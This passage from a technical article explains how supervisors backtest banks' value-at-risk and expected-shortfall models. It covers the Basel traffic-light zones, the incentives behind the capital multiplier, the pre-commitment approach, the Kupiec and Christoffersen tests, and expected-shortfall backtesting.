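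Supervisors can also withdraw permission to use the model. In 1996 the Committee told them to consider this for models with severe problems in their basic integrity. The current rules allow it for any model in the red zone.

### Limits for individual desks

The zones apply to the bank's whole trading portfolio. For individual trading desks, the Basel Committee sets fixed limits on exceptions, with no graduated penalty below them. The bank compares each desk's daily results with VaR forecasts at 99% and 97.5%, and a desk moves to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% in twelve months.

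These limits are much looser than the bank-wide zones. An accurate desk model averages 2.5 exceptions a year at 99% and about 6 at 97.5%, and it has about a one in 500,000 chance of more than 12 at 99%. A desk whose VaR is a quarter too low would average about ten at 99%, so it would usually be able to keep using its model.

A tighter limit would remove more good models along with the bad ones. If five exceptions disqualified a desk, a bank with 50 accurate desk models would lose about five of them a year by chance, and each would then need a clean record to return.

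The 97.5% limit adds little when a model understates every loss by the same proportion. If results are normally distributed, VaR would have to be about 40% too low to produce 30 exceptions at 97.5%, and the same model would have about 20 at 99%. The 97.5% limit can matter when a model gets the 99th percentile roughly right but underestimates smaller losses.

A desk that fails also leaves the portfolio used for the bank-wide backtest, which the bank updates every quarter.

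### Does the multiplier reward an accurate forecast?

The Basel Committee describes the backtesting add-on as a built-in incentive to keep the model's predictions good. For capital cost alone to provide that incentive, an accurate forecast has to cost the bank less than one that is too low.

If the earlier bank's "99%" VaR is really the 97th percentile and its daily results are normal and independent, the binomial formula gives it a 12.8% chance of a multiplier of 3.00 and a 22.1% chance of 4.00. The remaining probability is spread across the amber zone. The probability-weighted average of the 1996 multipliers is 3.63.

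An accurate model has an average multiplier of 3.05. The next table shows VaR in standard deviations times the average multiplier, calculated from unrounded figures, and the resulting capital for the $10 million portfolio.

| True coverage of the "99%" VaR | VaR in standard deviations | Average multiplier | Product | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 3.05 | 7.09 | $224 million |
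| 98% | 2.05 | 3.32 | 6.82 | $216 million |
| 97% | 1.88 | 3.63 | 6.83 | $216 million |
| 96% | 1.75 | 3.84 | 6.73 | $213 million |
| 95% | 1.64 | 3.94 | 6.49 | $205 million |

The accurate model requires the most capital of the five, even though the calculation assumes that supervisors always apply the add-on. The result is similar under the current multipliers. If a fault reduces expected shortfall and VaR by the same proportion, the bank with 97% coverage saves 3.6%, compared with 3.7% under the 1996 rules.

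A bank that understates its risk can still hold less capital than an accurate one, partly because the Committee set each add-on to correct only the shortfall suggested by the number of exceptions. An inaccurate model escapes the penalty in some years, so the add-ons in other years would have to exceed that shortfall to make up the difference. The bank with 97% coverage would need an average multiplier of 3.77 to hold as much capital as the accurate bank, but its average is 3.63.

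The other reason is that the 1996 multiplier is capped at 4, however many exceptions a bank has. A bank that reports less than about 76% of its true VaR therefore needs less capital than the accurate bank, even if it is in the red zone every year. A bank that reports half its true VaR needs $147 million. Doubling every add-on would give the accurate model the lowest capital requirement of the five in the table, but a bank reporting half its true VaR would still need less.

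Several economists have studied the same incentive with fuller models of the bank. Lucas (1998), in *Testing backtesting*, assumed that banks dislike holding capital because they could use the money elsewhere, and found that banks generally have a strong incentive to use models that underestimate VaR. Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, reached the same conclusion after varying the bank's planning horizon, attitude to risk and distribution of returns, and called for much stricter penalties. *Evaluation of the Basel VaR-based market risk charge* also concludes that the penalty is too weak, and proposes a procedure that also uses expected shortfall.

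Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, took a more favourable view, finding that capital requirements based on self-reported VaR, with backtesting, can be very effective at curbing a bank's risk and getting the bank to reveal it. The bank in their model chooses its reports and investments together and changes both over time, while the calculation above fixes them for a year. A bank that can adjust has good reason to report cautiously after its fourth exception, because the next one adds 0.40 to the multiplier, but much less reason after its tenth.

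*Banks Next Top Model* (2022) models banks as weighing lower capital now against possible penalties later. In this model, the penalty needed for honest reporting depends on how risk-averse the banks are. A cautious bank may care more about avoiding a multiplier of 4 than about a small average saving. A bank short of capital may weigh these differently, and *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* points out that the incentive to under-report arises as banks approach binding capital requirements.

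Ewerhart (2002), in *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection*, agreed that the add-ons are too weak to explain honest reporting, but also surveyed evidence that many banks were reporting more risk than they had. His explanation was that supervisors can't easily tell prudent banks from reckless ones and have to limit the risk of failure at both, so prudent banks restrict their trading more than they need to. He proposed that regulators discourage overly conservative reports, which the backtest never penalises.

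If the multiplier isn't enough to discipline banks, the supervisor has to rely on its other powers, above all the power to withdraw permission for the model. Suppose the standardised approach would require $300 million for the portfolio in the table. The bank with 97% coverage saves about $8 million on average by understating its VaR. If the understatement brings a 10% chance of losing permission to use the model, the saving disappears. The supervisor can therefore deter understatement without being certain to find it, as long as the bank believes it might.

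The threat of losing permission to use an internal model is also weak if the standardised approach requires little more capital than the model. A bank facing a very high multiplier could then prefer to give up its model. Ewerhart attributes part of regulators' weak leverage to simple and refined rules existing side by side.

### Pre-commitment: penalising losses instead of forecasts

While the internal models approach was still a proposal, the Federal Reserve asked for comments on a different way to create the incentive, the pre-commitment approach, in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). A bank would choose its own capital for trading risk and promise to keep its cumulative losses below that amount for a fixed period, perhaps three or six months. If it lost more, it would face a penalty, such as a fine, a higher capital charge or restrictions on trading.

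The pre-commitment proposal was a response to the weakness of backtests. According to the Federal Reserve, no one can estimate a 99% limit with much precision, and backtests have little power to detect models that substantially underestimate losses. Pre-commitment would not require supervisors to judge the VaR model. It would also give the bank credit for things the model leaves out, such as how quickly its traders can exit a losing position.

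The theory came from two of the central bank's economists, Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*. A simplified version shows how the incentive works. Let c be the cost of holding an extra dollar of capital for the quarter, and f the fine for each dollar of loss above the commitment K. The bank chooses K to minimise

c × K + f × (average loss in excess of K)

Raising K by a dollar costs c. It saves f if the loss L turns out to be larger than K. The bank therefore raises its commitment until

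P(L > K) = c / f

If each dollar of committed capital costs the bank 2 cents and each dollar of loss beyond the commitment brings a $2 fine, the bank commits enough capital to leave a 1% chance that losses exceed it. A portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million has a standard deviation of about $79 million over a quarter of 63 trading days, so the bank commits about $185 million. It has no reason to understate its risk, because a lower commitment would add more in expected fines than it saved in capital costs.

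The right fine depends on the bank's cost of capital, c, which the regulator can't observe. A second bank with the same portfolio and a capital cost of 4 cents would commit only $163 million and accept a 2% chance of a breach. Parkinson, an official in the Federal Reserve's research division, reported in *Commentary* (1998) that Kupiec and O'Brien had come to accept that a single penalty for all banks would not work. The penalty would have to reflect each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities. Parkinson made the same objection to Kobayakawa's proposal to offer banks a menu of capital requirements and matching penalties, because the regulator would need the same information to write the menu.

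Pre-commitment also works poorly for a bank in trouble. A bank that expects to fail has little reason to fear a fine it will never pay, and the Federal Reserve asked whether it should limit the approach to well-capitalised banks.

The New York Clearing House, an association of banks, ran a pilot over four quarters. The participating banks generally committed much less than three times their VaR, and none reported a loss above its commitment. The Clearing House concluded that the approach was viable, but Parkinson was not persuaded. No participant had a cumulative loss in any quarter, so a commitment of zero would have passed too.

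*Value at Risk and Precommitment* (Daripa and Varotto, 1998) describes a conflict between a bank's shareholders and its managers. Shareholders pay the fine, but managers choose the risks, and a manager who wants a reputation as a star trader gains from large profits without sharing fully in large losses. Tighter controls would reduce profit, so shareholders would tolerate some very risky positions. Daripa and Varotto thought a capital rule tied to VaR avoids this problem because it limits the risk a manager can take with a given amount of capital.

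Parkinson disagreed, pointing to the British bank Barings, where the fatal positions were hidden from senior management and would never have entered a VaR calculation. He argued that both approaches depend on internal controls to deal with such cases.

Parkinson did like the compromise suggested by Daripa and Varotto, who would let a bank set its own capital until it broke its commitment, then put it under a fixed rule, such as a VaR-based requirement, for a period of probation. His version would allow a bank to hold less than three times VaR, subject to a floor. If its quarterly losses exceeded the chosen amount, it would return to the internal models approach for an extended period, with a multiplier above 3. Under this scheme a good record would earn a discount, whereas under the Basel multipliers it only avoids a surcharge.

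When Parkinson wrote in October 1998, the Federal Reserve was still studying pre-commitment, but the Basel Committee was not actively considering it.

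## How many bad models a 250-day test catches

A backtest can flag an accurate model after an unlucky year (a false alarm, or type 1 error) or pass an inaccurate model after a lucky one (a miss, or type 2 error). A test's power is the probability that it flags an inaccurate model.

If a supervisor has only the number of exceptions over 250 days, it can adjust only the cut-off, the number of exceptions at which it flags a model. A cut-off of three catches 88% of models whose true coverage is 98%, but it also flags 46% of accurate models. Raising the cut-off to seven reduces the share of accurate models flagged to 1.4%, but 76% of those with 98% coverage now pass. A higher cut-off flags fewer accurate models but also misses more bad ones, because the two kinds of model can produce the same number of exceptions.

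The next table shows both errors for several cut-offs, using the binomial probabilities that the Basel Committee published in 1996. The percentages in the headings express coverage in money terms, assuming normally distributed results.

| Flag the model at | Accurate model fails | 98% coverage (VaR 12% too low) passes | 97% coverage (19% too low) passes | 96% coverage (25% too low) passes | 95% coverage (29% too low) passes |
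|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 26.2% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 (amber zone) | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 (red zone) | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

A one-percentage-point shortfall in coverage can materially reduce required capital. For the portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million, a model with 98% coverage gives a VaR of $20.5 million when the true figure is $23.3 million. With a multiplier of 3 applied to ten-day VaR, required capital falls from $221 million to $195 million. The error is larger if losses have fat tails. If they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a model with 98% coverage gives a VaR that is 23% too low.

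The Basel Committee wrote that accepting results in the green zone leaves "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". Its own figures support this for models with 95% or 96% coverage. A model with 97% coverage stays green about one year in eight, which some supervisors might still call small. But a model with 98% coverage stays green in 43.9% of years, so the test is not much better than a coin toss at catching an error worth $26 million of capital.

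Accurate models almost never fall in the red zone, but inaccurate ones often stay out of it as well. A bank whose VaR is 19% too low avoids the red zone in 77.9% of years, and one whose VaR is 29% too low avoids it in about one year in five.

### What a green or amber result is worth

The probability that a flagged model is bad depends on both the test's error rates and the share of banks with bad models. Suppose one bank in ten uses a model with 98% coverage and the other nine have accurate models. Out of 1,000 such banks, 56 of the 100 with bad models will be flagged for having five or more exceptions, and so will 97 of the 900 with accurate models. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged models are therefore accurate. If half of the banks had 98% models instead, five in six flagged models would be bad, but so would a third of the models in the green zone.

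If a fault persists, the test has more than one chance to catch it. If results are independent and the model stays the same, a model with 98% coverage has only an 8% chance of staying green in three separate years. An accurate model has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in the same three years, and a 68% chance over ten. A supervisor learns more from looking at several years together than from reacting to each year separately, provided the bank hasn't changed its model or business in between.

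The 10.8% false-alarm rate is also a best case, because it assumes that the bank knows the true distribution of its results. In practice, the bank has to estimate it from past data. Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, show that the usual method of estimating a distribution and then calculating VaR from it underestimates VaR on average. This happens even when the bank has chosen the right type of distribution, and the bias is worse with fat tails, small samples and high confidence levels.

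If a bank's daily results are normally distributed, and it estimates their mean and standard deviation from 50 days of data and multiplies the standard deviation by 2.33, losses will exceed its VaR on about 1.3% of days. Its chance of five or more exceptions is then roughly 22%, twice the official false-alarm rate, although the bank has made no modelling mistake. If the estimates use 250 days of data, the chance is between 12% and 13%. Pitera and Schmidt's correction for the normal case replaces 2.33 with a slightly larger number from Student's t distribution to allow for the uncertainty in the estimates.

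### Kupiec's test

The Basel zones respond only to too many exceptions. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that also responds to too few. It compares two explanations of a record with x exceptions in T days. One is that the true chance of an exception is p, which is 1% for a 99% VaR. The other is that it equals the observed share, x/T. The statistic is

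LR = 2 × ln [ ((1 − x/T) / (1 − p))^(T − x) × ((x/T) / p)^x ]

The ratio inside the brackets is the probability of the record under the observed share, x/T, divided by its probability under p. When x/T equals p, the two probabilities are equal and LR is zero. LR grows as x/T moves away from p.

With five exceptions in 250 days, the observed share is 2%. The 245 days without an exception contribute 245 × ln(0.98/0.99), or −2.49, and the five exceptions contribute 5 × ln(2), or 3.47. The sum is 0.98, and twice that is 1.96.

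If the model is accurate and the record is long, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects the model if LR is above 3.84.

| Exceptions in 250 days | LR | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | Reject |
| 1 | 1.18 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.11 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.09 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.77 | Accept |
| 5 | 1.96 | Accept |
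| 6 | 3.56 | Accept |
| 7 | 5.50 | Reject |

For a record with no exceptions, the statistic is 2 × 250 × ln(1/0.99), which gives the 5.03 in the table. The formula also has a term with zero raised to the power zero, but this equals 1 by the usual convention and drops out. Campbell's *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005) treats the statistic as undefined in this case because the formula contains the logarithm of zero.

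A year without exceptions is evidence that a 99% model's VaR is too high. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years. If results are normally distributed, a model whose VaR is about 24% too high has 99.8% coverage and no exceptions in 61% of years.

The chi-squared approximation is poor for a record of only 250 days. The test is meant to reject an accurate model in 5% of years, but it rejects after zero exceptions or after seven or more, which happens in 9.5% of years. Most of these false alarms come from years with no exceptions, so the test has little power to detect models that understate risk, the error that worries supervisors. It catches only 24% of models with 98% coverage. A test with the same false alarm rate that rejected only high exception counts would catch 53%.

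For a supervisor who cares only about understated risk, then, the Basel method of flagging high counts is the better use of the same data. A standard result in statistics shows that, if exceptions are independent, no other test based only on their number has more power against an understated VaR at the same false-alarm rate.

Campbell reports Kupiec's estimate that if a bank's reported VaR has 97% coverage, one year of data is enough to detect the problem 65% of the time. Campbell gives the threshold as eight exceptions, but the binomial formula gives a 50% chance of at least eight exceptions in 255 days and a 65% chance of at least seven, so Kupiec probably used a threshold of seven. With two years of data, the chance of detection rises to roughly 90%.

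### Simulated tests of realistic errors

The calculations so far assume a model that is wrong by the same proportion every day. Real models' estimates are often too low in some weeks and too high in others, because they adjust late to changes in volatility. To find out how well the test detects such models, researchers simulate a portfolio whose true risk they know, estimate its VaR with a faulty model, run the backtest and repeat this many times.

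In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) simulated 1,000 records of 250 days each. Volatility in the simulations rose after large moves in either direction and then faded slowly. He set Kupiec's test to flag an accurate model about 5% of the time and applied it to seven inaccurate models.

| Wrong model | Flagged by Kupiec's test |
|---|---|
| Constant volatility, set 18% below its long-run level | 52.3% |
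| Constant volatility at the correct long-run level | 21.4% |
| Constant volatility, fat-tailed distribution | 30.5% |
| Moving average of past volatility, fast-moving | 5.1% |
| Moving average of past volatility, slow-moving | 10.3% |
| Historical simulation over 500 days | 23.2% |
| Correct volatility, fat-tailed distribution | 81.7% |

The highest figure is for a model that overstates risk. Its fat-tailed distribution makes its VaR about 35% too high, so it usually has no exceptions, and it never had more exceptions than the true model in any of the 1,000 runs. Among models that sometimes understate risk, the test caught at most about half.

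The 5.1% for the fast-moving average equals the false-alarm rate, so the test could not distinguish this model from the true one. This low power matters little because, as Lopez points out, the model's volatility estimates were very close to the true ones. The constant-volatility model with the correct long-run level is more troubling. It understates risk when markets are volatile and overstates it when they are calm, so its exceptions come in clusters, and the total over a year often looks normal.

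Campbell ran a similar experiment and added the case of a bank that knows its risk exactly but reports only part of it. Over 1,000 simulated years, Kupiec's test flagged the bank at these rates:

| VaR under-reported by | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 19.4% |
| 15% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 69.0% |
| 25% | 79.7% |

The exceptions in this experiment are independent, so the binomial formula should give nearly the same results. It gives 69% for the 20% case but 89% for the 25% case, which suggests that the table's last figure is a misprint or a simulation error. The upper rows matter more to supervisors, who are more likely to see a small understatement than a huge one. A bank that reports 10% less than its true VaR saves $22 million of capital on the example portfolio before any penalty, and the test catches it about one year in five.

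### What more data would buy

The test is weak mainly because an accurate 99% model averages only two or three exceptions a year, and chance can easily double that number. A longer window, a lower confidence level, or counting several desks together would help by providing more exceptions.

Any test can catch more bad models by flagging more banks, so a fair comparison needs the same false-alarm rate for every test. The next table uses 10.8%, the rate for the Basel amber zone. Because exceptions come in whole numbers, no cut-off gives exactly this rate for the other tests. The calculation therefore also flags a fraction of the records one exception below the cut-off. Over 500 days, for example, it flags every record with nine or more exceptions and 62% of those with eight. Daily results are again assumed to be normal and independent.

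| Test | Expected exceptions, accurate model | Catches VaR 12% too low | Catches VaR 19% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR, 250 days | 2.5 | 56% | 87% |
| 99% VaR, 500 days | 5 | 74% | 98% |
| 99% VaR, 1,000 days | 10 | 92% | over 99% |
| 97.5% VaR, 250 days | 6.25 | 61% | 91% |
| 95% VaR, 250 days | 12.5 | 62% | 91% |

Lengthening the window improves the test most. With four years of data, it misses 8% of the 98% models instead of 44%. But the longer test is slower, and a bank's portfolio and model can change completely in four years. An old model's exceptions are weak evidence about its replacement.

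A longer window can lower the chance of catching a new fault. Suppose a model was accurate until an update six months ago reduced its coverage to 97%. A 250-day window contains 125 days from before the update and 125 from after it, and the chance of five or more exceptions is 56%. A 500-day window contains the same 125 days from after the update but 375 from before it, and at the same false-alarm rate its chance of detecting the fault is about 42%. The Basel Committee said it chose a twelve-month window, with a count every quarter, to balance having as many observations as possible against testing regularly.

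Lowering the VaR confidence level helps the test catch bad models, but by less than the increase in exceptions suggests. An accurate model has five times as many exceptions at 95% as at 99%. When VaR is 12% too low, though, the share of days with an exception doubles at 99%, from 1% to 2%, but rises only from 5% to 7.3% at 95%. This smaller relative increase nearly cancels the benefit of having more exceptions, and most of the remaining gain is already achieved at 97.5%.

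The advantage of a 95% VaR can be greater for other kinds of error, such as clustered exceptions. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) simulated 572 trading days and applied a test that checks both the number and the clustering of exceptions. The test detected the same degree of clustering 83.9% of the time with a 95% VaR and 42.6% of the time with a 99% VaR.

A lower confidence level also tests a different part of the distribution. Suppose the example portfolio's results follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and the bank's model assumes a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation. The model's 99% VaR is $23.3 million, below the true $26.2 million, but its 95% VaR is $16.4 million, above the true $13.6 million. A backtest at 95% would find about eight exceptions a year instead of the expected 12.5, so the model would look too cautious even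 though it understates the large losses that the capital is meant to cover. A backtest at 99% would find more exceptions than expected on average, but it would flag the model in only 26% of years.

In 1996 the Basel Committee acknowledged the argument that the 99th percentile is harder to estimate reliably than lower ones. It chose 99% anyway because it wanted the test to match the confidence level that set the capital requirement. That reason has weakened since the capital requirement switched to expected shortfall at 97.5%, although the 99th percentile still lies inside the tail that expected shortfall averages.

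**Pooling desks** means counting each desk's exceptions separately and adding the counts. Ten desks produce 2,500 desk-days a year. If their results were independent, a cut-off of 32 exceptions would flag ten accurate desks about 10% of the time and ten desks with 98% coverage more than 99% of the time. A single desk's record could not come close to that detection rate in a year.

Desks do not have independent results, though, because one bad day in the markets can hit several of them at once. If exceptions at any two of n desks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total count is larger by a factor of

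1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With ten desks and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 2,500 desk-days carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 450, which is less than two years of a single desk's results.

Pooling also makes a fault in a single desk harder to detect. If nine desks are accurate and one has 97% coverage, the expected total rises only from 25 exceptions to 30, and the pooled test catches the problem about 38% of the time even if the desks are independent. Testing the faulty desk alone, with a cut-off of five exceptions, would catch it 87% of the time. But using that cut-off for all ten desks would produce at least one false alarm among the nine accurate desks in 64% of years. Pooling is therefore better for errors that the desks share, such as a common volatility estimate, while separate tests are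 better for errors specific to one desk.

### Why the Committee accepted a weak test

The Basel Committee knew that the test would miss many bad models, and in its 1996 text it asked supervisors to keep this in mind when interpreting the results. It still preferred an imperfect test to judgement alone.

The count was also practical because any bank could produce it, any supervisor could check it, and it needs few statistical assumptions. It works for any distribution of profits and losses, because an accurate 99% model has a 1% chance of an exception each day whether the tails are thin or fat. The main assumption is that one day's exception does not make another more likely, and Campbell shows that the count can mislead when this fails. Four exceptions on consecutive days leave the bank in the green zone, while eight spread evenly over the year raise its multiplier, although the four in a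 row may be the stronger sign of poor risk management.

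## Tests that use more than the number of exceptions

Against a VaR of $23.3 million, four losses of $24 million count the same as four losses of $240 million. The count also ignores the order of the days, and it treats the other 246 days alike because any loss on them stayed within the forecast. Statisticians have designed tests that use the timing and size of the exceptions and the results on days without exceptions, but most of these tests need more information from the bank, and some need more than a year of data.

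### When the exceptions fall

If a model is accurate, an exception today does not change the chance of one tomorrow. A model that reacts slowly to volatility breaks this condition, as the constant-volatility models in Lopez's simulations did.

Christoffersen published a test for this in 1998. According to Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, it compares independence with an alternative in which the chance of an exception depends on whether the previous day was one. The test sorts each pair of neighbouring days by what happened on both. Let n01 be the number of times an exception followed a day without one, n11 the number of times an exception followed an exception, and n00 and n10 the corresponding numbers for days without an exception. The estimated transition probabilities are

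π01 = n01 / (n00 + n01)

π11 = n11 / (n10 + n11)

If exceptions are independent, both should be close to the overall share, π = (n01 + n11) / (n00 + n01 + n10 + n11). The statistic has the same form as Kupiec's, with the probability of the record under two separate transition probabilities divided by its probability under a single one:

LR = 2 × ln [ ((1 − π01)^n00 × π01^n01 × (1 − π11)^n10 × π11^n11) / ((1 − π)^(n00 + n10) × π^(n01 + n11)) ]

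The test rejects independence if LR is above 3.84. The next table shows the results for two records of 250 days with five exceptions each. In one record the exceptions are weeks apart, and in the other they all fall in one week.

| | Scattered | One week |
|---|---|---|
| n00 | 239 | 243 |
| n01 | 5 | 1 |
| n10 | 5 | 1 |
| n11 | 0 | 4 |
| Chance of an exception after a normal day (π01) | 2.0% | 0.4% |
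| Chance of an exception after an exception (π11) | 0% | 80% |
| LR | 0.20 | 31.0 |

Kupiec's statistic is 1.96 for both records, and both raise the Basel multiplier by the same amount. Christoffersen's test does not reject the scattered record but rejects the clustered one by a wide margin. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the number and timing of exceptions, with a threshold of 5.99. The joint statistic is 2.2 for the scattered record and 32.9 for the clustered one.

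The test detects only dependence between one day and the next. If the five exceptions fall on alternate days over two weeks, the four counts are the same as for the scattered record, and LR is again 0.20. If just two of the five exceptions fall on consecutive days, LR is 3.15, and the record also passes.

Duration tests use the number of days between exceptions instead. With an accurate 99% model, the chance of an exception tomorrow is 1% however long ago the last one was, so the gaps follow a geometric distribution with an average of 100 days. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004) approximated this with an exponential distribution and tested it against a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of an exception can rise or fall with the time since the last one. That chance falls if exceptions cluster. With an accurate model, the chance that the four gaps after an exception all last two days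 or less is about one in six million, so a duration test can detect the alternating pattern. But an accurate model has only two or three exceptions a year, so a year of data contains only one or two gaps to test.

Supervisors rarely test more than the number of exceptions. Moldenhauer and Pitera (2017), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, say that people typically judge whether exceptions are independent by looking at a chart of them.

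### The whole forecast distribution

A bank's risk model forecasts a distribution of results, and VaR is one point on it. The probability integral transform uses the rest. For each day it takes the loss L that occurred and works out the probability the model had given to a loss of that size or less:

U = F(L)

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the loss will be at most x. For the portfolio with normal results and a daily standard deviation of $10 million, a loss of $15 million gives a U of 0.933, and a gain of $5 million gives 0.309. An exception to the 99% VaR is a day on which U is above 0.99.

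If the model is accurate, the values of U are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because results fall in each part of the forecast distribution as often as the model predicts. A model that understates volatility produces too many values near 0 and 1, because large losses and gains are more frequent than it predicts. A model that overstates volatility produces too many values near the middle. The values should also be independent from day to day, so the same data can be used to test for dependence over time.

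Suppose the bank's standard deviation is 12% too low, which gives its 99% VaR a coverage of 98%. The bank should have about 64 days a year with U in the lowest or highest tenth of its range, compared with 50 for an accurate model. The difference is 2.3 standard deviations of the number expected under an accurate model. The same error raises the average number of exceptions from 2.5 to 5, an increase of only 1.6 standard deviations. So when an error affects every day equally, the days without exceptions contain useful evidence that the exception count leaves out.

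A test of the whole distribution can pass a model that describes ordinary days well but misses the rare large losses. It can also reject a model for faults in the middle of the distribution that don't affect capital. Berkowitz (2001) therefore concentrated on the tail. The test treats every U below a chosen level, such as 0.975, as equal to that level. It then converts the values to a standard normal scale and checks whether those beyond the cut-off fit a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

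### Why critics thought expected shortfall was untestable

The size of losses has mattered more since expected shortfall replaced VaR in the capital rules. Expected shortfall is awkward to test because it is an average over the worst days, so no single day has a realised value to compare with the forecast. Gneiting showed in 2011 that it is also not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function gives the correct forecast, and only that forecast, the best expected score.

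A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule has the true value as its unique best answer, so that a forecaster who reports the truth gets the lowest average penalty. Squared error does this for the mean. For VaR at level α, one suitable penalty for a forecast v is

v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − α)

Raising v by a dollar adds a dollar to the penalty every day and subtracts 1 / (1 − α) dollars on each day when the loss exceeds v. The two effects cancel when the loss exceeds v on a share 1 − α of days, which makes v the VaR by definition.

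No scoring rule for expected shortfall alone always gives the correct forecast the lowest average penalty. Portfolio A loses exactly $20 million every day, and portfolio B loses $40 million on 1.25% of days and nothing on the others. Both have a 97.5% expected shortfall of $20 million, because half of B's worst 2.5% of days have $40 million losses and the other half have none. A scoring rule that worked would therefore give a $20 million forecast the lowest average penalty for each portfolio. Now suppose a bank tosses a fair coin every morning to decide which portfolio to hold. Its average penalty for any forecast is the average of the penalties under A and B, so $20 million would still be the best forecast. But the worst 2.5% of days now consist of $40 million losses on 0.625% of days and $20 million losses on the other 1.875%, so the true expected shortfall is $25 million.

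Gneiting wrote that the lack of a penalty that rewards the right forecast "may challenge the use of the expected shortfall as a predictive measure of risk". Moldenhauer and Pitera report that many others read it as evidence that expected shortfall couldn't be backtested efficiently. The argument was that, without such a penalty, past results can't show which forecast was right.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) proposes changing the risk measure. It shows that only two kinds of measure satisfy both a set of economic axioms and elicitability. These are median shortfall, which is the median loss on the worst days, and the mean. Median shortfall at 97.5% equals VaR at 98.75%, so a supervisor could test it by counting exceptions.

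Using median shortfall would bring back the weakness that led the Basel Committee to drop VaR. The earlier portfolio, which loses $200 million on one day in 200, has a median shortfall of $24.3 million, and this doesn't change if the rare loss doubles to $400 million. Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall can miss large losses too, and give an example in which the rare loss grows but expected shortfall stays the same. In their example, however, the loss also becomes less likely, almost exactly in proportion to its growth. When only the size of the loss changes, expected shortfall rises, from $59 million to $99 million for the earlier portfolio.

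### Testing is different from ranking

Acerbi and Szekely (2014) answered that elicitability concerns comparing models. A supervisor needs a scoring rule to decide which of two models forecasts better. Checking whether a single model is consistent with what happened requires only a statistic whose behaviour is known when the model is right. Variance isn't elicitable on its own either, and statisticians routinely test it.

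One of their tests, known as Test 2, looks at days when the loss exceeds the 97.5% VaR. On each such day it divides the loss by the forecast expected shortfall, and it adds up the results. In the sign convention where a positive value means understated risk, the statistic for 250 days is

Z = (sum of L / ES on days when L > VaR) / (250 × 0.025) − 1

An accurate model should have 6.25 such days a year on average, and the losses on them should on average equal the forecast expected shortfall, so Z should be close to zero. Z rises if there are too many of these days or if the losses on them are too large. Suppose a bank has ten, with losses averaging 1.2 times the forecast expected shortfall. The ratios of loss to expected shortfall then sum to 12, and Z is 12/6.25 − 1 = 0.92.

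According to Moldenhauer and Pitera, Acerbi and Szekely suggested thresholds of 0.7 and 1.8 for Z, which create three zones. If results are normally distributed, Z for an accurate model exceeds 0.7 in about 5% of years and 1.8 in about 0.01%, close to the probabilities behind the Basel zones. If the bank's VaR and expected shortfall are both 12% too low, Z exceeds 0.7 in about half of years. Counting exceptions to the 99% VaR, with the same false-alarm rate, detects the problem in 41% of years.

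The gain is limited because extreme losses vary so much in size. For the normal portfolio, losses on the worst 2.5% of days average $23.4 million with a standard deviation of $3.4 million. If results follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average is $29.1 million and the standard deviation is $18 million. A year has only about six of these days, so under the t distribution their average has a standard error of about $7 million, which is more than the $5.7 million difference between the two expected shortfalls that the supervisor wants to tell apart.

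### Scoring VaR and expected shortfall together

Forecasts can also be ranked. Fissler and Ziegel (2016) found scoring rules that give the best expected score to the correct pair of VaR and expected shortfall, although no such rule exists for expected shortfall alone.

The VaR penalty above shows why VaR and expected shortfall can be scored together. Its average is lowest when v equals the true VaR, and that lowest average is the expected shortfall. Once VaR is known, expected shortfall is therefore the mean of a number the bank can observe every day, and squared error is a suitable penalty for a mean. Emmer and colleagues (2015) suggested this two-step procedure.

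The daily number is very uneven, though. If the 97.5% VaR is $19.6 million, the number is $19.6 million on every day without a larger loss. On a day with a loss of $30 million, it is 19.6 + (30 − 19.6) / 0.025, or about $436 million. The average takes many days to settle near the true value of $23.4 million.

A supervisor can use a joint score to compare a bank's model with its predecessor or a simple benchmark. The model with the better score may still not be good enough to set capital, so the supervisor would also need to test the bank's model on its own.

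### Several VaR levels at once

Kratz and colleagues proposed a test similar to exception counting. Expected shortfall is the average of VaR over all levels above 97.5%, so a model that estimates VaR accurately at several of those levels should get expected shortfall roughly right. With four levels, the bank reports its VaR at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. For the normal portfolio, these average about $22 million, below the expected shortfall of $23.4 million, but the gap doesn't affect the test, which uses the levels only as boundaries between ranges of losses.

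Every day falls into one of five groups, depending on how many of the four VaR figures the loss exceeds. An accurate model should have 243.75 days in the lowest group and 1.56 in each of the others. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up

(observed days − expected days)² / expected days

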